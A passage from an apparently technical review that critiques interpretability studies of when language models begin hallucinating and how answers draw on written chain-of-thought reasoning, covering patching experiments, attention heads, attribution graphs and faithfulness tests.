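Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, intervened inside a network, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The study first drew 20 random continuations of each of 61 prompts and kept the *bifurcating* prompts, defined as those with at least two correct and two hallucinated continuations. For example, some runs continue "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with "Naypyidaw", the capital, and others with "Yangon". Because the prompt is the same, differences between prompts can't explain why some runs go wrong.

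The paper's prompt counts are inconsistent. The abstract and the appendix give 27 bifurcating prompts, but the rows of the main table add up to 28 because the table includes 13 prompts with a false premise, while the appendix marks 12. The results on how the runs diverge refer to 27, 25 or 24 prompts in different passages, and their averages by category are based on 32. The patching experiment used eight. These discrepancies don't change the general pattern, but they make it hard to know which prompts a given figure describes.

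Akarlar compared the predictions of correct and hallucinated runs at each step. Before the first token, the KL divergence between them was exactly zero. One step later, it rose above 0.5 for 23 of 25 prompts. Akarlar's interpretation is that the model settles into one of two *attractor basins*, states that draw a run in and hold it there.

The zero divergence and the jump after it would appear in any system that writes one word at a time, even a program that only looks up word pairs in a table. Suppose that after "called", the program picks "Naypyidaw" or "Yangon" at random. After "Yangon" it writes a full stop 90% of the time and a comma 10% of the time, and after "Naypyidaw" it writes a full stop 20% of the time and a comma 80%. If its runs are grouped by the city it picks, the divergence before that word is 0, because both groups have the same prefix and so the same probabilities. At the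 next step the divergence is 1.15 because the groups now have different inputs, although the program is still using the same table.

Akarlar accepts part of this argument, calling the zero a check on the method and saying that the experiment measures the effects of the first differing token, not the mechanism behind it. The study therefore can't show that a new mechanism starts at that token. It also concerns a different kind of error from the one in a long biography, since many of these runs are wrong from their first word rather than turning from supported to invented content.

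The study also found that a linear probe could predict how often a prompt would lead to hallucination before the model had written anything. The probe used the internal vector at the last token of the prompt, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual rate. There was no significant correlation, however, within the group of prompts about fictitious things or within the group with false premises, so the probe mainly detected what kind of prompt it was. If the kind of prompt largely determines the risk of hallucination in advance, a later switch is less necessary to explain it.

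### Patching between correct and hallucinated runs

In the patching experiment, Akarlar replaced the residual stream at the newest position of one run with the one from another run of the same prompt. *Corruption* inserted a hallucinated run's state into a correct run, and *correction* did the reverse. At the step after the first token, corruption succeeded in up to 87.5% of trials (at layer 20) and correction in up to 33.3% (at layer 24). Akarlar takes this asymmetry as evidence that the hallucinated state is easy to enter and hard to leave.

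Each figure is the highest among 28 layers, with 24 trials per layer, so chance has probably raised both. Repeated measurements differ widely. At layer 20 and the same step, corruption succeeded in 87.5% of trials in one series and 58.3% in another. Correction succeeded in 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% of trials in three series. Averaged over all layers, the success rates were 68.5% for corruption and 16.0% for correction.

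The study reports suitable controls only for correction. When Akarlar sampled the eight prompts again without a patch, 10.4% of the answers were correct. With patches from correct runs of other prompts, 12.5% were. The average correction rate of 16.0% is only a little higher. The study compares the corruption result with the same 10.4%, but that is a rate of correct answers, and the comparison should be with how often runs end in hallucination without a patch. In the original samples from the 27 prompts, 55% of continuations were hallucinated and 32% were correct. For the eight patched prompts, with only 10.4% correct, the share of hallucinations without a patch could be as high as 90%.

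The asymmetry might therefore have nothing to do with attractors. Suppose that any patch disturbs the run enough to make the model choose its answer again, and that it then hallucinates 70% of the time and answers correctly 15% of the time. Corruption would succeed in 70% of trials and correction in 15%, close to the measured averages, because the model hallucinates more often than it answers correctly on these prompts. Patching a correct run with the state of another correct run would test this. If that also produced many hallucinations, the disturbance would be responsible rather than the hallucinated state.

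Akarlar also patched several steps in a row, and correction rose from 12.5% with one step to 33.3% with four. Akarlar's explanation is that patching one step is not enough to move the model out of the basin. But each patched step is also another chance to change a written word, and later steps can build on any words from a correct answer that are already in the text. Corruption also rose with more steps, from 58.3% to 75.0%.

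### Gradual drift and abrupt onset

Other researchers describe hallucination as building up slowly. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, added context to questions in 15 rounds and compared the answers and internal states of six models after each round. Some of the added text was relevant but contained subtle errors, and the rest was irrelevant or misleading. In Llama3.2-1B, the share of hallucinated answers rose from 78% to about 90% with relevant context. With irrelevant context, the share soon reached 100% in all six models.

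The internal measurements levelled off after five to seven rounds, probably because the measure was close to its maximum. Wei and colleagues instead conclude that the models' attention had locked into a new pattern that resists correction. They base this on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which settled at about 0.69. Its maximum is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.693. To compare attention over a short prompt with attention over a longer one, they filled the missing positions of the shorter distribution with values close to zero, so any attention to the new text counts as change. The divergence was already between 0.67 and 0.68 after the first round.

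The data also show signs of errors. The results table gives exactly the same ten numbers for Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B in round 7, and again in round 15. Even if the trend is real, it comes from separate answers to increasingly long prompts, so it doesn't show that a model drifts while writing one answer.

Chakrabarti found that the share of unsupported claims rises roughly in a straight line from the beginning of an answer to the end. Individual answers could still change abruptly, because if each turned from fully supported to fully invented at a random point, the average would also rise in a straight line. The labels in RAGTruth mark many short unsupported passages instead of one permanent turn, but they can't show whether the model's internal state changed abruptly. Annotators have to choose where each passage begins, and a state that changed slowly could still produce its first false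 word at a definite point.

### What a test at the onset would measure

Two of these studies alter a model's internal state during generation. Akarlar patches whole vectors at one layer, mostly just after the answer has begun. When entropy suddenly rises in an otherwise confident answer, Deng and colleagues add a summary of the image to the model's internal representation. They report better accuracy on six sets of problems, which suggests that adding the image information again helps the model. Neither experiment disables the same components at a supported claim and an invented one to see which claim depends on them.

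In the composer's biography, such a test could compare the first tokens of the places of birth and death, since both are claims of the same kind. The researcher would keep the text fixed and disable the recall components at "Graz" and then at "Vienna". An effect at "Graz" and none at "Vienna" would prove little, because recall has nothing to contribute when the model hasn't stored the fact. Testing the components that favour "Vienna" would be more informative. If they raise its score by 2 points at both places but recall outweighs them at the first, only the balance has changed. If they are inactive at "Graz" and necessary at "Vienna", that would be evidence of a change of circuit.

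Researchers could look for the mechanisms involved among features that depend on whether a model knows a person or thing. Chakrabarti cites work by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) in which such features control whether a model refuses to answer or hallucinates. For answers based on a document, researchers could start with the in-context and parametric heads that Kahardipraja and colleagues identified. They would disable each group at the last supported detail and at the first invented one, then do the same with pairs of supported details as a control.

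## Answers reached through written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called *chain of thought*. Asked how many pens remain if someone buys 3 boxes of 4 and gives away 5, a model may write "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7" and then give 7 as its answer. By then, the answer is already in its own text, so the model might work on the question at first and later switch to reading what it has written. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that models generate the final answer in the same way as the reasoning, so the software doesn't impose such a switch.

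### Two sources for the same word

The first detailed study of the mechanism used Llama-2 7B, which is small and old by current standards. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, gave it puzzles about invented creatures, so that it couldn't rely on facts from training. In one puzzle, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the question is whether Max is bright. The model repeats that Max is a lempus and that lempuses are tumpuses, and concludes "Max is a tumpus". Then it repeats that tumpuses are bright and concludes "Max is bright". The researchers analysed ten predictions in this text. In some, the model selects which statement comes next. In others it copies the rest of a statement, or combines two statements into a new one, such as "Max is a tumpus".

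The attention heads that mattered for combining statements were also enough for deciding and copying, although the researchers had expected a separate circuit for each kind of prediction. At each of the ten predictions, they could replace the outputs of 475 to 663 of the model's 1,024 heads with averages, and the model kept 88 to 100% of its accuracy. They conclude that the model uses almost the same components throughout the reasoning.

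Part of this overlap comes from the method, because the researchers used one ranking of the heads for all ten predictions, so the 361 heads that remained at the last prediction also remained at the other nine. A third of a model's heads could also contain several smaller circuits. The result shows that a common pool of heads is sufficient, but not that the model needs the same heads every time.

Dutta and colleagues then traced where the attention heads that write each word got it. Some paths led to the question, others to the model's own text, and a few to worked examples earlier in the prompt, where the same word had a different role. For the first four predictions, the word came from the prompt. For the next two, some heads read it from the model's own text. The word came from the question again for the seventh and eighth predictions, and heads read the generated text again for the last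 two. The source alternates partly because heads can't read a word from the model's text before the model has written it. The word "bright", for instance, isn't there until the eighth prediction. The tracing relied on attention and on the words that each head's output promotes, without disabling any path, so it can't show which source the model needed.

The study also describes a "functional rift" in the middle of the network. In the first half of the layers, attention heads mostly promote word pairs familiar from training. After the 16th of the 32 layers, they increasingly promote words that follow the current word in the prompt, and all the heads that write the answer are in this second half. This shift occurs across layers within a single prediction and was similar at all ten predictions, so it is not evidence of a switch between tokens.

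### Heads that follow the reasoning

Newer reasoning models put a marker between their reasoning and their answer, which is an obvious place to look for a switch. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied three small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, meaning they were trained on the larger model's outputs. After reasoning, these models write a worked solution. R1-Llama-8B solved 94.1% of a set of mathematics problems when it reasoned first, but only 77.5% when the researchers made it skip the reasoning.

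In the middle layers, the researchers found heads that attend strongly to the reasoning while the model writes its answer. They call these *reasoning-focus heads*. As the answer progresses, these heads' attention moves forward through the reasoning from the start, often stopping near words like "wait" or "alternatively", where the model started to check its work. Few of these heads were among the ten strongest induction heads or retrieval heads.

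At least one reasoning-focus head is active before the answer begins. While simplifying an expression whose correct form ends in −24, R1-Qwen-1.5B wrote in its reasoning that the constant was 0. As it did so, one reasoning-focus head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0. The model had apparently used the 0 from the vanished cubic term as the constant. If other reasoning-focus heads also attend to earlier text during the reasoning, the marker changes what they attend to without activating a new circuit.

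To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, Zhang and colleagues used pairs of questions such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does. They made the two texts the same length and ended the reasoning in both with a fixed phrase that states the result. Then they took the residual stream at the stated result in the pentagon text and inserted it into the hexagon text. They measured the effect as

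(LD − LD_hexagon) / (LD_pentagon − LD_hexagon)

where LD is the logit of "5" minus the logit of "6" after the patch, and the other two terms are its values in the unpatched texts. The score rose by up to about 0.5. The researchers describe this as highly effective in flipping the answer, but if the model favours "5" in one text as strongly as "6" in the other, a score of 0.5 leaves the two answers level.

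The patch worked in the early and middle layers. In later layers its effect faded, while patches at the end of the answer began to work. The result therefore seems to move from the reasoning to the answer in the middle layers, roughly where the reasoning-focus heads are. Zhang and colleagues did not disable those heads or trace a circuit. The effect was also larger when the reasoning and the answer presented the result in the same format, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help in that case. They may have measured ordinary copying of a stated conclusion rather than use of the steps that led to it.

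Where a head attends also does not reliably show how much it matters. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) measured the importance of heads in Qwen3-14B separately for different phases of a task in which the model writes codes for items in a note. Among the 16 most important heads for choosing a code's first letter, importance had no correlation with how strongly a head favoured the relevant lines of the code list. The most important head attended mainly to the reasoning so far. For later characters, seven of the top 16 heads put 28 to 74% of their attention on the part of the code already written. This is some of the best evidence that different heads matter at different points in a text, but the change depends on the kind of token and would recur with every new code.

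In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), 29% of the final answer token's attention went to the reasoning and 71% to the question. Shuffling the reasoning showed that much of this 29% depended on the text's position rather than its content, so an attention head can attend to the reasoning without using that content.

### The same heads with and without reasoning

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, disabled the heads they identified in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, using 32 word problems. They first recorded the output of every attention head at every token of a written solution. Then they inserted these outputs, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately, at the position just before the number. No single head moved the model far towards the predictions it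 made with reasoning, so they combined the most effective heads and then set those heads to zero. The table shows how many of the 32 problems the model still solved.

| Heads disabled | With written reasoning | Direct answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Selected heads | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Random heads | 12 | 5 | 11 |

The selected heads are not used only for written reasoning, because they also mattered for bare equations such as "14 + 312 =". Disabling a circuit used only for written reasoning would leave the other two columns unchanged. The comparison for direct answers is inconclusive because disabling random heads did nearly as much damage. The selection may also favour heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. When Dura and colleagues selected heads by their response to random numbers instead of real activations, disabling those heads left only 4 or 9 problems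 solved with reasoning, depending on the selection measure.

The experiment disabled the heads at every token of the reasoning, so one wrong word early on could have made the rest wrong. Locating a switch would require disabling the heads only during the reasoning and, separately, only at the answer, with the text held fixed in both cases.

### A graph for each reasoning step

Researchers can use attribution graphs to compare one part of the reasoning with the next. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built a graph for each *reasoning step*, a line of working such as "5 + 9 = 14" that usually takes many generation steps. They replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders, traced the influences on the output and pruned each graph. They then reduced each graph to statistics, including the number of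 active features, their strength and how densely they were connected. A classifier used these statistics to predict whether the step was wrong.

The table shows the AUROC on three kinds of problem. GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems in words.

| Test problems | Best other method | Graphs, trained on the same kind | Graphs, trained on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | – |
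| True-or-false logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, but catching 95% of wrong arithmetic steps would also flag 37% of correct ones. The signs of an error differ between tasks, since a classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on GSM8K than a method that used only the model's output scores. The shape of the graph contributed least. Removing the statistics on connections lowered the arithmetic score to 0.91, while removing those on the strength and influence of features lowered it to 0.88.

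Zhao and colleagues tested the causes of two errors by changing the activity of individual features. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early. The graph showed a very active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected the other error by strengthening a feature that was not active enough. These cases show that individual features can influence what the model writes next, but two cases are too few to estimate how often such corrections work. Because the multiplication feature is in the last layer, it may only promote the multiplication sign after earlier layers have chosen the operation.

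To look for a switch, researchers would have to compare consecutive steps rather than right and wrong ones. Two steps can produce different statistics with the same components, and many wrong steps had statistics close to those of correct ones. The graphs also have the limits described earlier, including missing causes of attention. But they include the text's tokens as nodes, so researchers could use them to look for steps where influence shifts from the question to the reasoning, then test those steps causally.

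Such graphs take more computation to build when the reasoning is longer. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore trace only a few informative tokens in each sentence. They arrange the resulting circuits in a graph of the whole reasoning. To detect reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, they compare this graph with one built from the model's representations of the sentences. However, their links between sentences represent order and similarity, so a strong link doesn't mean that the model used one sentence to write the other.

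### Changing the written reasoning

If a model has switched to reading its own text, changing that text should change the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports two such tests. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed no more than 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Replacing it with incorrect reasoning changed more answers on many tasks, including over half of the answers in every model on a task called Anachronisms. The models could thus often answer without the reasoning but also follow incorrect reasoning, as we would expect if both the question and the reasoning influence the answer.

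Removing a model's written reasoning can also overstate the importance of its content. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of when models choose to intervene, found that a model without any reasoning intervened almost every time, because it lacked the usual format as well as the content. Compared with neutral filler, the reasoning's content had a modest effect.

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one reasoning step at a time and measured the model's confidence in its final answer. Steps after a point 70 to 85% of the way through the reasoning, which they call the *reasoning horizon*, had little or negative effect. The model may have settled on an answer at that point. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) likewise finds that models often write many more tokens after their predicted answer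 has stopped changing. But the late steps may simply repeat results that are still available earlier in the text. The horizon also doesn't show that the model uses different components before and after it, because Ye and colleagues vary which step they corrupt but always measure the same final prediction.

### What a handover would look like

A test needs two predictions where the predicted word already appears in both the question and the model's own text. In the puzzle about Max, "tumpus" in "Max is a tumpus" and "bright" in "Max is bright" both qualify. The researcher would change the model's earlier sentence to "Lempuses are rompuses" before the first prediction and, in a separate run, to "Tumpuses are cold" before the second. If only the second change affected the model's prediction, the model might have begun to rely on its own text.

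As with the names in the Hamlet text, the words the model writes would show only which influence is stronger. Suppose the question adds 3 points to the logit of the original word at both predictions, while the model's text adds 2 points to whichever word it contains at the first prediction and 4 at the second. After the changes to the text, the model would still write "tumpus" at the first prediction, by 3 points to 2, but would write "cold" at the second, by 4 points to 3. It would appear to have switched from the question to its own text, although both contributed each time and the question's contribution stayed the same. The logits would reveal a change of balance instead, because changing the text would affect them at both predictions.

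Even if the model switched entirely from reading the question to reading its own text, this would not establish a change of circuit, because the same attention heads could read "tumpus" in the question and "bright" in the generated text. The researcher would have to find the heads that carry the effect of the changed sentence at the second prediction, then test for a double dissociation between them and the heads that read the question at the first prediction. Blocking attention to the question only at the newest position would not remove the question's influence, because the cached keys and values of the model's own text already contain information from the question.

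None of these studies changes the text at two points and also removes the same heads at both. Dutta and colleagues came close by testing groups of heads at each of ten predictions, but they tested mainly whether a group was sufficient. The parallel paths they found also make a single switch point less likely. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models work on a problem directly from the question while also following the written steps, and the two approaches converge in later layers. If both remain active, the balance between them can shift several times in one answer, towards the written steps when an intermediate result is needed and back to the question when a new fact is needed.
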